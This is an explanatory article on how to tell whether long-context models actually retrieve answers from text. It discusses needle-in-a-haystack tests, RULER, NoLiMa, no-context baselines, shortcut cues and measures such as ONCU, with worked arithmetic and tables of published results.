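# How to tell whether a long-context model found its answer in the text: explanation, faithfulness and mechanistic measures

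## What does a long-context retrieval score measure, and what does it leave out?

Long-context retrieval benchmarks test whether a language model can find a piece of information in a long text. The tester takes a long document (the haystack), inserts a short passage containing a fact (the needle), and asks a question that the needle answers. The usual score is answer accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Since 2023, developers have cited these scores as evidence of how much text their models can use, and researchers have used them to compare more efficient ways of running models on long inputs.

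A correct answer shows that the model produced the right words, but not whether those words came from the needle or whether the question led the model to it. Researchers have several ways to find out, from controls on the input to experiments on the model's internal states. Most of these require some knowledge of how a model processes text.

### Tokens, the context window and attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. The context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, including the document, the question and the answer. When a session outgrows the window, the usual remedy is to replace the work so far with a summary, which OpenAI calls "compaction" on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The model can then no longer consult the original wording.

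Nearly all of these models are transformers, and the component of a transformer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one is the attention head. For each token the head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the key describes what a position has to offer, the query describes what would be useful at the current position, and the value is the content to pass along. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, compares the operation to looking something up in a dictionary, except that the head matches the query against every earlier key and returns a blend of all the values, weighted by how well their keys match. The weight that position i gives to position j is

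a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all positions up to i. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023) point out in *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers* that attention weights add up to one, so only a few positions can receive a large weight, however long the text is. A token can draw only on what comes before it, and most retrieval tests put the question last, so the needle's keys and values do not depend on the question. A head can still use the question to pick out the needle, but the question cannot explain anything that made the needle stand out earlier.

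A model stacks many layers of heads, and each layer works on the output of the one below. Above the first layer, the vector at each position already contains information from earlier positions, so a needle's content may spread to other positions before the model starts to answer. The model keeps all the keys and values in memory while it writes, and this key-value cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares more than ten methods of shrinking or avoiding the cache, using a needle test as one of its measures.

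### How the tests work

Mohtashami and Jaggi devised the passkey test to check a method for extending LLaMA 7B, which was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Their prompt opens with a warning that important information is hidden in irrelevant text. It then repeats a few filler sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue."), states the pass key twice, and adds more filler. It ends with "The pass key is", which the model has to complete. The key is a random number between 1 and 50,000, placed at a random position, and the amount of filler sets the prompt's length. They ran 50 prompts per length and counted an answer as correct if the first integer in the model's next 100 tokens was the key. The original model could still find the key slightly past 2,048 tokens but then failed completely, while the extended one stayed accurate beyond 32,000.

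Greg Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test, from November 2023, replaced the filler with essays by Paul Graham and the number with a sentence about San Francisco, and varied the sentence's position systematically. The documentation of his software, *Needle In A Haystack*, describes placing the statement in the long text, asking the model to retrieve it, and repeating this over a range of document depths and context lengths. Depth is the needle's position as a percentage of the way through the text. In his results, *LLM Context Length Testing*, GPT-4 was tested at 15 depths for each of 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with a second run at the longer lengths, and Claude 2.1 was tested at 35 depths for each of 35 lengths up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 started to become less accurate at long lengths when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way through the text. Claude 2.1 got steadily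 worse as the text grew. Because the answers were free text, a language model graded them, with GPT-4 grading Claude 2.1's answers.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) made this a standard benchmark. It has 13 tasks, three of which use a single needle of the form "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". These three differ in the surrounding text (passkey filler or Graham's essays) and in whether the model must return a seven-digit number or a 32-digit identifier. Each model gets 500 examples at each of six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The prompt supplies the opening words of the answer, and the scorer checks whether the target string appears in the output. Nearly all of the 17 models tested were close to perfect on the plain needle task, but their scores dropped sharply on the harder ones.

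RULER reports one score per context length and doesn't break it down by the needle's depth, which Hsieh and colleagues list as a limitation. A model may also read less text than the reported length. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) truncates prompts to fit models with small context windows, and notes that such a model can still succeed if the needle happens to be in the part that was kept. The question also repeats the needle's words, an overlap that the later benchmark NoLiMa removes.

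By 2026 the leading laboratories were advertising results on harder relatives of these tests. The long-context part of an Anthropic system card, the document a laboratory publishes about a model's capabilities and risks, lists two: GraphWalks and the second version of MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). In MRCR, as LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* page describes it, the model gets a long synthetic conversation in which the same request recurs and must retrieve one particular instance. Anthropic, announcing Claude Opus 4.6, called the eight-needle version a needle-in-a-haystack benchmark. Its own figure for that model at one million tokens was 76%, according to R&D World, which set it against 26.3% for Gemini 3 Pro in Google's evaluation card of November 2025. GPT-6 Astra did far better on OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark: the blogger Simon Willison gives 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens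 and 96.3% from there to a million. (OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Artificial Analysis notes.)

Newer models do not always score higher on long-context retrieval. In a table that All Things How took from the system card of Claude Opus 4.7, the million-token MRCR score drops from 78.3% for Opus 4.6 to 32.2% for Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7 was better at software engineering. The score alone does not show whether Opus 4.7 misses the passage, picks the wrong one of eight similar passages, or finds the right one and reproduces it badly. High scores are also hard to interpret. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a comparison of benchmarks for memory and long context, describes RULER as rewarding the ability of a model's attention mechanism to locate a planted phrase. That is a claim about what happens inside the model, but RULER records only whether a string appeared in the output.

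### The intended pathway and its substitutes

In an invented example, a haystack has 1,000 sentences, or about 20,000 tokens at twenty tokens a sentence. One sentence reads "The archive key is kept by Mara". The question is "Who keeps the archive key?", and the model answers "Mara".

The intended pathway is the route to the answer that the item's designer had in mind. Saying that the model took it is a causal claim with two links. The first link is from the question to the needle. The model selects that sentence because the question is about the archive key, and would have selected a different sentence if the question had been about the boiler. The second link is from the needle's content to the answer. The model writes "Mara" because the needle names her, and would have written "Tomas" if the needle had named Tomas.

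A model can be right without taking this route, in at least four ways.

- It may know the answer from training. Nobody could know about Mara, but a tester who hides the capital of Australia in a novel learns little from the reply "Canberra". On RULER's question-answering tasks, which use existing datasets, Hsieh and colleagues saw the model Yi-34B drift towards its no-context baseline (its accuracy with the text withheld) as they added distracting paragraphs.
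- A cue may mark the needle. If Mara's is the only personal name in the haystack, a model that answers every "who" question with the odd name out gets full marks. The passkey test is open to the same trick, since its filler contains no other number. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) puts the ease of the task down to how different the key's sentence looks from the text around it.
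- A second passage may give the answer away, say "Mara overslept, so nobody could open the archive". Working it out from there arguably takes more skill than reading the needle. It is still a different skill from the one the tester set out to score.
- The model may guess. If the haystack keeps mentioning the same four people, a random pick is right a quarter of the time. In the passkey test, blind luck works once in 50,000 tries.

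Some arithmetic shows how little the score pins down. Let r be the share of items on which the model takes the intended pathway, and assume that it then always answers correctly. Let s be its success rate by any other means on the remaining items. Accuracy is then

A = r + (1 − r)s, so that r = (A − s) / (1 − s).

If A is 95% and s is 25%, r is about 93%, so substitutes barely inflate the score. But s covers every substitute, including the cue. If the cue alone is enough to score 95%, the same result is compatible with r = 0. Using a random number as the answer nearly eliminates prior knowledge and luck, but the model can still use the cue if the needle stands out from the surrounding text.

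A passage is necessary if the model no longer gives the answer when the passage is removed, and sufficient if the model still gives the answer when only that passage is left. In the archive item, the tester deletes the needle to check necessity and the other 999 sentences to check sufficiency. The expected results are as follows.

| What produced "Mara" | Question led to the needle | Needle's content fixed the answer | Needle necessary | Needle sufficient |
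|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended pathway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prior knowledge | No | No | No | Yes, but so is an empty text |
| Cue (the only name) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second passage | No | No | No | Usually |
| Guess among four recurring names | No | No | No | Yes, since one name is left |

The cue passes both checks just as the intended pathway does, because the model reads the needle and copies from it, even though the link from the question is missing. The necessity check can also make the opposite error, because a model that did use the needle may fall back on a second passage when the needle is removed and give the same answer. The same two terms apply to parts of the model, such as the retrieval heads that fetch the needle's content as the model answers.

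Many systems also explain their answers by citing a passage or writing out their reasoning. Faithfulness is the degree to which such an explanation or citation reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a model guesses "Mara", then searches for a sentence that mentions her and cites it. The citation supports the answer but is unfaithful, because the model had chosen the answer before it found the sentence.

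### Construct validity

Psychologists have long designed tests for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they call the central difficulty construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for language models as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark targets. For the paper, 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

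Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For a needle test, the phenomenon is retrieval from long text, the task is an item like the archive one, and the metric is usually whether the answer contains a certain string. The claim tends to be much broader, such as that the model can use a million tokens.

In one well-known case, a retrieval score made a model look worse than it was. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* reported that a small change to the prompt raised the model's retrieval accuracy from 27% to 98%. According to Willison (2023), in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, the change was to start the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The Decoder attributed the effect to the model's reluctance to answer from a single sentence that seems out of place in its document. If so, the model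 could find the needle all along, and most of the original failures came from that reluctance. But the added words also make the model quote a sentence before it answers, which may help it search, so the result doesn't fully separate reluctance to answer from difficulty finding the needle.

A model can get a perfect needle score and still do poorly on broader tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 100 on their needle test but 45.2 on LongBench, a collection of tasks such as question answering, summarisation and code completion. Shrinking the cache also affected the two scores differently. At twofold compression, InfLLM, which drops tokens while the model is still processing the prompt, lowered the needle score to 22.7 but LongBench only to 42.5. H2O, which drops tokens after the model has processed the whole prompt, left the needle score at 100 even at eightfold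 compression, while LongBench fell to 43.4. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a technical report from the retrieval company Chroma, found that performance degrades unevenly as inputs grow, even on deliberately minimal tasks. These results are evidence against reading a needle score as a measure of general long-context ability, though not against using it to measure how well a model finds needles.

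The narrower claim still needs support, and two recommendations by Bean and colleagues apply here. The first is to measure the components of a phenomenon separately. For retrieval, that would mean one score for finding the needle and another for using its content, but the passkey test, Kamradt's test and RULER all report a single score for both. The second is to control for abilities that the benchmark isn't meant to test. Where world knowledge could help, they recommend measuring that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores. For a needle test, the easiest way to measure it is to ask the same questions without the haystack.

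## Can a model answer correctly without reading the text?

Many long-context benchmarks contain questions about real people and places. Models can answer a good share of these questions from memory, as shown by their accuracy without the text (the no-context baseline).

A model may already know an answer because its training data included the benchmark itself or because it learned the same fact elsewhere. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, draws this distinction and points out that conventional contamination checks, such as searching the training data for the benchmark's wording, cannot detect the second kind of knowledge. The distinction hardly matters for a retrieval test, because either kind lets the model answer without the needle, and the no-context baseline detects both.

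### How much do models already know?

In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the questions from 2WikiMQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue without the text. The questions in all three sets draw on several documents. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. These are the results for six of the models, in per cent, with the ordinary HotpotQA score for comparison.

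| Model | 2WikiMQA, no text | MuSiQue, no text | HotpotQA, no text | HotpotQA, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 27 | 41 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33 | 17 | 39 | 71 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23 | 14 | 37 | 60 |
| Phi-4 | 35 | 12 | 27 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28 | 10 | 27 | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28 | 12 | 26 | 64 |

For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, A = 69% and s = 41%, so the earlier formula gives r of about 47%. The intended pathway may therefore account for fewer than half of the items, and accounting for cues in the text could lower this estimate further.

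MuSiQue has the lowest baselines. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because the other two sets are older, and so more likely to be in the training data, and because MuSiQue's questions depend more closely on their passages. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) also found that every model it tested without context scored above zero, and suggests that contamination has less effect on questions with more reasoning steps. But scores on those questions were generally lower even when the models had the right documents, so part of the drop without context may just reflect harder questions.

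The baseline also depends on how strongly the tester pushes the model to answer. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports a best-guess score of 0.67 without the text on HotpotQA questions, but close to zero on a set of questions about financial figures. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, instead tested three models on each of its 1,604 questions without the text and told them to abstain unless they were confident. It then removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the models answered correctly.

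Letting a model abstain when it is tested without the text gives a closer measure of what it knows, while forcing it to guess measures how often it can be right by any means. The forced guess is the better baseline for correcting a benchmark score, because the model can also guess in the benchmark itself. This baseline has to be measured on the model under test, since RECON's filter keeps questions that only one of three models can answer without the text.

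Even a well-measured baseline shows only what the model could have answered without the text. A model that already knows the answer may still have read it in the needle, and this overlap between what the model knows and what the text contains is also a problem for methods that try to attribute a single answer to a passage.

### Changing the question

Fang and colleagues also tested models by keeping the text and changing the question. In the archive example, a rephrased question might be "Which person looks after the archive key?", and a contradictory one "Who has never kept the archive key?". A model that reads the text should still answer "Mara" to the first but not to the second. Some contradictory questions have no answer, so the models were allowed to reply "I don't know".

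If accuracy drops when questions are rephrased, the model's answers may depend on the exact wording, possibly because it memorised the benchmark. Answers drawn from general knowledge should survive rephrasing. On 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 83% to 50%, but Phi-4's rose from 63% to 80% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 60% to 70%. Gains of that size suggest that rephrasing itself made some questions easier or harder, so the drops are weaker evidence of memorisation.

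Without the context, Qwen3-8B scored 27% on 2WikiMQA, 28% on HotpotQA and 7% on MuSiQue in tests by Fang and colleagues. The older Qwen2.5-7B scored 24%, 26% and 9%. Fang and colleagues conclude from the Qwen3 results that newer models have much more leakage than their predecessors, but these scores don't show that.

On contradictory HotpotQA questions, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 37%. Fang and colleagues interpret this as heavy reliance on memory. But the original answer is still in the text, so a model could also give it by reading the right passage and overlooking the word "never". The scores fit that explanation better. If memory caused the repetition, one would expect the models with the highest no-context scores to repeat the original answer most. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest no-context scores on HotpotQA, yet they repeated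 it least (18% and 13%). The test seems to measure the first link of the intended pathway, from the question to the needle, at least as much as it measures memory.

LastingBench's detection algorithm flags an item as leaked if the model answers correctly without the text, fails the rephrased question, or gives the original answer to the contradictory question. The second condition is too loose, because a question that the model gets wrong in every wording also counts as leaked. With DeepSeek-R1 as the detector, the algorithm flagged 81% of 2WikiMQA, 71% of HotpotQA, 61% of MuSiQue and 77% of MultiFieldQA, a set of single-document questions. These figures are probably far too high as estimates of how much the model had memorised.

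### Rewriting the evidence

For the flagged items, Fang and colleagues rewrite the evidence so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. The procedure has four steps.

1. DeepSeek-R1 answers a rephrased version of the question from the full text and writes out its reasoning.
2. A search program combines the reasoning, question and answer into one query and selects the passages most similar to it.
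3. DeepSeek-R1 tries to answer from those passages alone, which is a sufficiency check. If it fails, the search starts again.
4. A language model writes several versions of the passages that contradict the original facts (in one illustration, "Dubai" becomes "Mars"), and one version replaces the original in the text.

To choose among the versions, they compute

CPPL = PPL(q) − PPL(q | passage)

where PPL is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text, and q is the question. They pick the version with the highest value, on the grounds that it contradicts the model's knowledge most strongly. Taken at face value, though, the formula favours passages that make the question easier to predict, which sounds more like relevance than contradiction.

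GPT-4o's HotpotQA score fell from 69% to 45% on the rewritten benchmark, which Fang and colleagues interpret as the removal of inflated performance. In a comparison where a model generated a random new answer and changed the evidence to match, GPT-4o scored 49%. So 20 of the 24 lost points appear with almost any change to the answer. This fits the view that memory had been helping, but it also fits two less interesting explanations. The altered passage may conflict with others that still reflect the old fact, or the model may find the altered passage but not use it, as when it reads about Mars and still answers "Dubai", which isn't a retrieval failure. Some scores also rose, such as Qwen2.5-7B's on MuSiQue, from 23% to 33%.

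### When the text and memory disagree

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) report in *Harnessing the Unseen* that models rely more on memory as the text gets longer. They started with WhoQA, a dataset with several passages and answers for each name. They asked each model several versions of each question without any text, and kept only the names for which its answer never changed. Mistral-7B, for example, always described Wang Nan as a table tennis player. They then gave the model either a passage about that Wang Nan or one about a speed skater of the same name, and varied the amount of irrelevant text around the passage. Each model had its own set of 300 examples.

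Both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B followed the passage more reliably when it agreed with their memory. The gap widened with the length of the text and reached 10 points for Llama. When the passage and memory disagreed, the share of answers from memory rose as the text grew, but it stayed small. In the version that Fu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, the scale of the graph for these answers only goes up to 15%, so the models followed the text far more often than not. The conflict was also mild, since the speed skater exists and the passage about him is true.

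When a model can answer from memory, a plot of accuracy against text length can understate how much retrieval declines. If the model misses the relevant passage more often in longer texts but answers from what it learned in training, it will often still be right on familiar questions.

Models can also get worse at answering from memory when the prompt contains text. Fu and colleagues put the same questions into unrelated texts. The models had consistently answered every question from memory, but in this test the scores labelled on the graph range from 50% to 70% for Mistral and from 20% to 60% for Llama. A baseline measured with an empty prompt may therefore overstate how much memory contributes in the real test. For a needle test, a fairer baseline would keep the haystack and remove only the needle.

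STRING, a method of encoding word positions for long texts, made the models more likely to take a wrong answer from irrelevant text. It also improved their scores on HotpotQA questions where the text had the answer and their memory was wrong. A benchmark whose questions can be answered from either the text or memory would combine the gain and the loss in one score.

Fu and colleagues then built a hybrid needle test that requires both abilities. The question might be "What is the favorite thing of the person who wrote The Stranger?", and the needle gives Albert Camus's favourite thing. The model has to recall the author before it can look for the sentence. With one such sentence in the haystack, Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.7%. When they added three similar sentences about other authors, its score fell to 71.8%. The three smaller models they ran on the ordinary needle test stayed above 98% with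 the same additions. With a single needle, a model can apparently skip the recall step and copy the only sentence about anybody's favourite thing.

A short output limit can make a model's score on the hybrid test misleadingly low. Qwen2.5-14B scored 54% when it could write 32 tokens and 93% when it could write 64, because it tended to write that the information wasn't there before giving the answer.

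### Invented entities

A tester can write texts about things the model has never encountered, instead of measuring its prior knowledge. For *CL-bench* (2026), experts invented material, altered real facts or used obscure ones, and spent about 20 hours on each text and its tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) gives examples such as the legal system of a fictional country, and reports that GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of the tasks without the text.

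A low baseline like that shows that the model can't get the answers from memory, but not how much memory helps on ordinary texts. Comparing an invented benchmark with a factual one doesn't show this either, because one may be harder. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by pairing real documents with fictitious versions of them. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and asks 12 questions about each. Every introduction has ten fictitious versions, made by replacing people, places, companies, dates and numbers. Rules keep each version coherent, so that events stay in order and parts still add up to their totals. The documents average only about 1,300 to 3,200 characters depending on the theme, so this is not a long-context test, but the comparison would work at any length.

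All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the fictitious versions when the questions required reasoning and the answer changed with the entities. All nine also did worse, six of them significantly, on questions whose answer is stated outright in the document, which are closest to a needle test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model overall, at 95.7% on the factual documents and 92.3% on the fictitious ones, so it made 1.78 times as many errors on the fictitious ones. A small gap isn't always a good sign, because Llama-3.1-8B's was only 1.4 points but it scored under 80% on both versions.

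Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the factual documents helps models in some way other than direct copying of remembered answers. They checked how often a wrong answer on a fictitious document matched the answer to the factual original, and found a match in only 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on reasoning questions and at most 1.0% on extractive ones. They leave the mechanism open. Familiar names, for example, might make a document easier to follow even if the model takes every fact from the text.

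However, their check can miss a model's reliance on memory. Once every name in a document about the Apollo programme is fictitious, the text may no longer prompt the model to recall Apollo. The model would then be unlikely to give the remembered answer, even if it had relied on that answer when the names were real. A low rate of remembered answers on fictitious documents is therefore weak evidence about whether the model relied on memory for the factual ones.

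Accuracy fell as the share of fictitious entities rose to about half, then partly recovered as the share rose further. A document that mixes real and invented facts can therefore be harder for a model than a fully invented one. LastingBench's rewriting creates such a mixture, which may explain some of its large drops in accuracy.

### The four-condition protocol

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) adds three conditions to the no-context baseline and uses the same model, questions and scoring in all four.

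- No evidence: the model gets only the question.
- Full context: it gets the whole text.
- Retrieved evidence: it gets a few passages that a search program has picked from the text.
- Oracle evidence: it gets only the gold passages, which the dataset's annotations mark as supporting the answer.

The oracle condition shows how well the model does once somebody else has found the needle. Xia's measure, oracle-reference normalized context utilization (ONCU), compares the other scores with it:

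ONCU(c) = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

Here S_c is the score in the condition of interest, either full context or retrieved evidence. Suppose a model scores 40% without evidence, 90% with the gold passages and 75% with the full text. The gold passages raise the score by 50 points and the full text raises it by 35, so ONCU is 35/50 = 0.70.

One way to interpret the 0.70 is to imagine that the model finds the evidence on a share r of the items and does as well there as with the gold passages. On the rest, it does no better than with no evidence. Then

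S_full = r · S_oracle + (1 − r) · S_no

and solving for r gives Xia's ratio. The earlier formula for r is the special case in which S_oracle is 100%. For this model it would give only 58%, because it blames retrieval for questions that the model gets wrong even with the gold passages in hand. The interpretation does assume that memory works equally well with and without a long text, which the results of Fu and colleagues make doubtful.

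Xia tested five open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, scoring answers by their word overlap with the reference answer (F1). On generated questions, Qwen3-14B scored 0.01 without evidence, 0.53 with the full text and 0.995 with the gold passages, for an ONCU of 0.54. On HotpotQA, the three scores were 0.30, 0.69 and 0.80, for an ONCU of 0.79. When the model no longer had to find the passages, most of its shortfall from a perfect score disappeared on the generated questions, but only some of it did on HotpotQA.

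In a further test on generated questions, ONCU fell steeply as the text got longer. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.999 at 4,000 tokens, 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, the model recovered almost nothing unless the evidence was in the last fifth of the text. Xia interprets this as a failure to locate and use evidence in long inputs. But the score roughly halves each time the length doubles, which would also happen if the model received only about the last 5,000 tokens. Xia set the context window to 32,768 tokens and left the longest texts out of the main comparison to avoid truncation, but given this pattern, it would still be worth checking how much of each prompt reached the model.

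ONCU becomes unstable when the gold passages add little to accuracy. If a model gets 88% without evidence and 90% with the gold passages, the denominator is two points. A full-text score of 89% then gives an ONCU of 0.5, 91% gives 1.5 and 87% gives −0.5. With 100 questions, a single answer changes ONCU by 0.5.

Xia computes ONCU for groups of similar questions and discards any group in which the oracle score is no higher than the no-evidence score. For the three main models, this removed 9 or 10 of the 38 HotpotQA groups, all made up of comparison questions. Gemma3-12B scored 0.775 on its discarded groups both with no evidence and with the gold passages. The rule keeps groups in which the oracle score is only slightly higher, so the ratio has a small denominator and can be unstable. Xia limits each value to between 0 and 1 when averaging, which hides the extreme ones. Weighting groups by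 their denominators reduces the influence of the unstable ones, and it raised Qwen2.5-14B's full-context ONCU on HotpotQA from 0.906 to 0.948. Xia also reports the underlying scores next to the ratio, so readers can see when the denominator is small.

Xia describes ONCU as a behavioural measure, which cannot show that a particular passage or internal computation caused an answer. On the archive item, a model that always picks the odd name out would have an ONCU of about 1, because it fails without the text and succeeds with either the needle alone or the full haystack. Mara is invented, so the model cannot answer from memory, but it can still answer by picking the odd name.

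## Which cues in the text give the needle away?

A needle can stand out because the question repeats its words, it looks different from the text around it, it sits in a telltale position, or it is the only passage that could answer the question. Researchers usually test a cue by removing it and measuring how much accuracy falls.

Shared words differ from the other cues because they depend on the question. A model that matches words therefore makes at least part of the link from the question to the needle, unlike a model that only looks for odd sentences.

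### Words shared by the question and the needle

In most needle tests, the question repeats much of the needle. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) measured the share of the question's words that also occur in the needle. It was about 90% for Kamradt's test and 57% for RULER's single-needle tasks. They then built a benchmark, NoLiMa, in which it is 7%.

One needle in Modarressi and colleagues' test is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?". The two sentences share no useful word, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, which takes two steps of association instead of one. The haystacks consist of short snippets from ten books. Modarressi and colleagues removed sentences with words similar to the question's key words. They also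 had Llama 3.3 70B scan the books for anything that might answer a question by accident, and checked by hand what it flagged. The 58 question-needle pairs, 26 needle positions and five haystacks make 7,540 tests per model at each context length.

To check that the associations themselves are easy, they measured each model's base score on texts of 250 to 1,000 tokens. These are the results for six of the 12 models, in per cent.

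| Model | Base score | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.0 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 87.4 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 82.7 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.9 | 73.5 | 39.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 84.0 | 61.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 54.4 | 31.9 | 14.2 |

At 32,000 tokens, ten of the 12 models scored less than half their base score. The base score is slightly high because it takes each pair's best result from three short lengths. GPT-4o mini, for example, has a base score of 84.9% but scored only 67.7% at 1,000 tokens. Writing out reasoning helped, but on the ten hardest pairs the reasoning model o1 still fell from 99.9% to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparisons within a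 single model are more useful.

In the most informative of these, Modarressi and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B with two kinds of question that put back words shared with the needle. The direct question names the opera house. The multiple-choice question still asks about Dresden or Saxony but offers four names, including Yuki.

| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
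| Direct | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| One-step association | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| One-step, four names offered | 98.7 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| Two-step association | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Two-step, four names offered | 96.3 | 94.6 | 87.2 |

The direct question restores the shared words but also removes the need for any association. The multiple-choice version keeps the association, and guessing explains little of its advantage, since correcting 87.2% for a one-in-four guess still leaves about 83%. But the three wrong names come from the books, while Yuki's name occurs only in the needle. A model could look up all four names and pick the one whose sentence seems planted, without using the link to Dresden. The result is therefore good evidence that a shared name helps the model find the needle, but weaker evidence about whether the model then makes the association.

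Words shared with the question can also mislead a model. When Modarressi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's key word, GPT-4o's effective length (the longest text at which it keeps 85% of its base score) fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

Models also did worse when the needle mentioned the opera house before Yuki's name. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that this is because a token can draw only on earlier tokens. The vectors at "Semper Opera House" can therefore contain Yuki's name only if it comes first, in which case an attention head that finds the opera house also finds the name. Modarressi and colleagues did not test this explanation inside the model.

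### A needle that looks out of place

NoLiMa's needles are still sentences planted in unrelated books. A model that could reliably spot planted sentences would have done well on it, so being out of place doesn't seem to be enough on its own to give a needle away, at least in a haystack that mixes many styles and contains many other names.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the cue more directly in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*. In their benchmark, LongBioBench, the needle and the haystack are both invented biographies. For example, the model might have to name a man's hobby from the sentence "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting". They also put the same needles into Paul Graham's essays. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M scored 7.9 points higher with the essays when it had to retrieve one fact, and 28.3 and 88.9 points higher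 in harder versions where it had to retrieve more. Yang and colleagues conclude that models use the mismatch between needle and haystack as a shortcut, and more so when the task is harder.

The growth of the gap doesn't support the second half of that conclusion. When a question asks for several facts, LongBioBench counts the answer as correct only if every fact is right. Suppose a model finds each fact 99.9% of the time among essays and 92% of the time among biographies. The gap is then 7.9 points for one fact, 34 points for five and 89 points for thirty, even though the model searches the same way each time.

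The first half also has a problem. Moving the needle from the essays to the biographies makes it less conspicuous, but also surrounds it with many sentences about other people's hobbies, which nearly answer the question. A cleaner test would use biographies that mention no hobbies except Andrew Jimenez's.

MLRBench, a benchmark in seven languages, comes close to that. In *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2026) hid simple facts such as "John took the football to the garden" in three kinds of text: synthetic text that resembled the facts in form but didn't overlap with their content, natural text, and random noise. In texts of 2,000 to 12,000 tokens, average accuracy was 72% in the synthetic text, 74% in the natural text and 75% in the noise. Accuracy never differed by more than four points between any two kinds of text at the same length.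 This suggests that most of LongBioBench's gap comes from the competing facts rather than the needle's appearance, although Hengle and colleagues used much shorter texts and different tasks.

Hengle and colleagues call information "a priori identifiable" if a model can pick it out from surface cues without understanding how it bears on the question. They take the term from Michelangelo, a benchmark that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2024. Its questions are about how pieces of the text relate to one another, so spotting one conspicuous sentence is not enough to answer them. MRCR also guards against this shortcut, because its candidate passages all look alike.

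Sileo (2026), in *Logic Haystacks*, removed the mismatch differently, by generating the whole text from logical formulas. The model has to find the evidence for a contradiction in up to 2,048 sentences of simplified English, or about 25,000 tokens. The distractors look like evidence but provably don't interfere with it, so a choice marked wrong can't be a right answer that the benchmark missed. Sileo describes performance as "already crumbling at 128 sentences", or about 1,600 tokens. But finding a contradiction is harder than looking up a fact. To measure how much the uniform text adds to the difficulty, one would have to test the same logical problems in unrelated padding.

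Models may also locate or copy a needle more easily when it is a number rather than a phrase. Several models in LongBioBench, including Qwen2.5-7B, were most accurate when retrieving a birth date. Rarity probably doesn't explain this, because every biography can supply rival dates. The passkey test and RULER's number tasks also use numbers as needles, so they may give models the same advantage.

Looking odd can also lower a score, as it may have done for Claude 2.1.

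### A telltale position

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved a school maths problem from the end to the middle of a long prompt otherwise filled with worked maths problems. At 64,000 tokens, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle.

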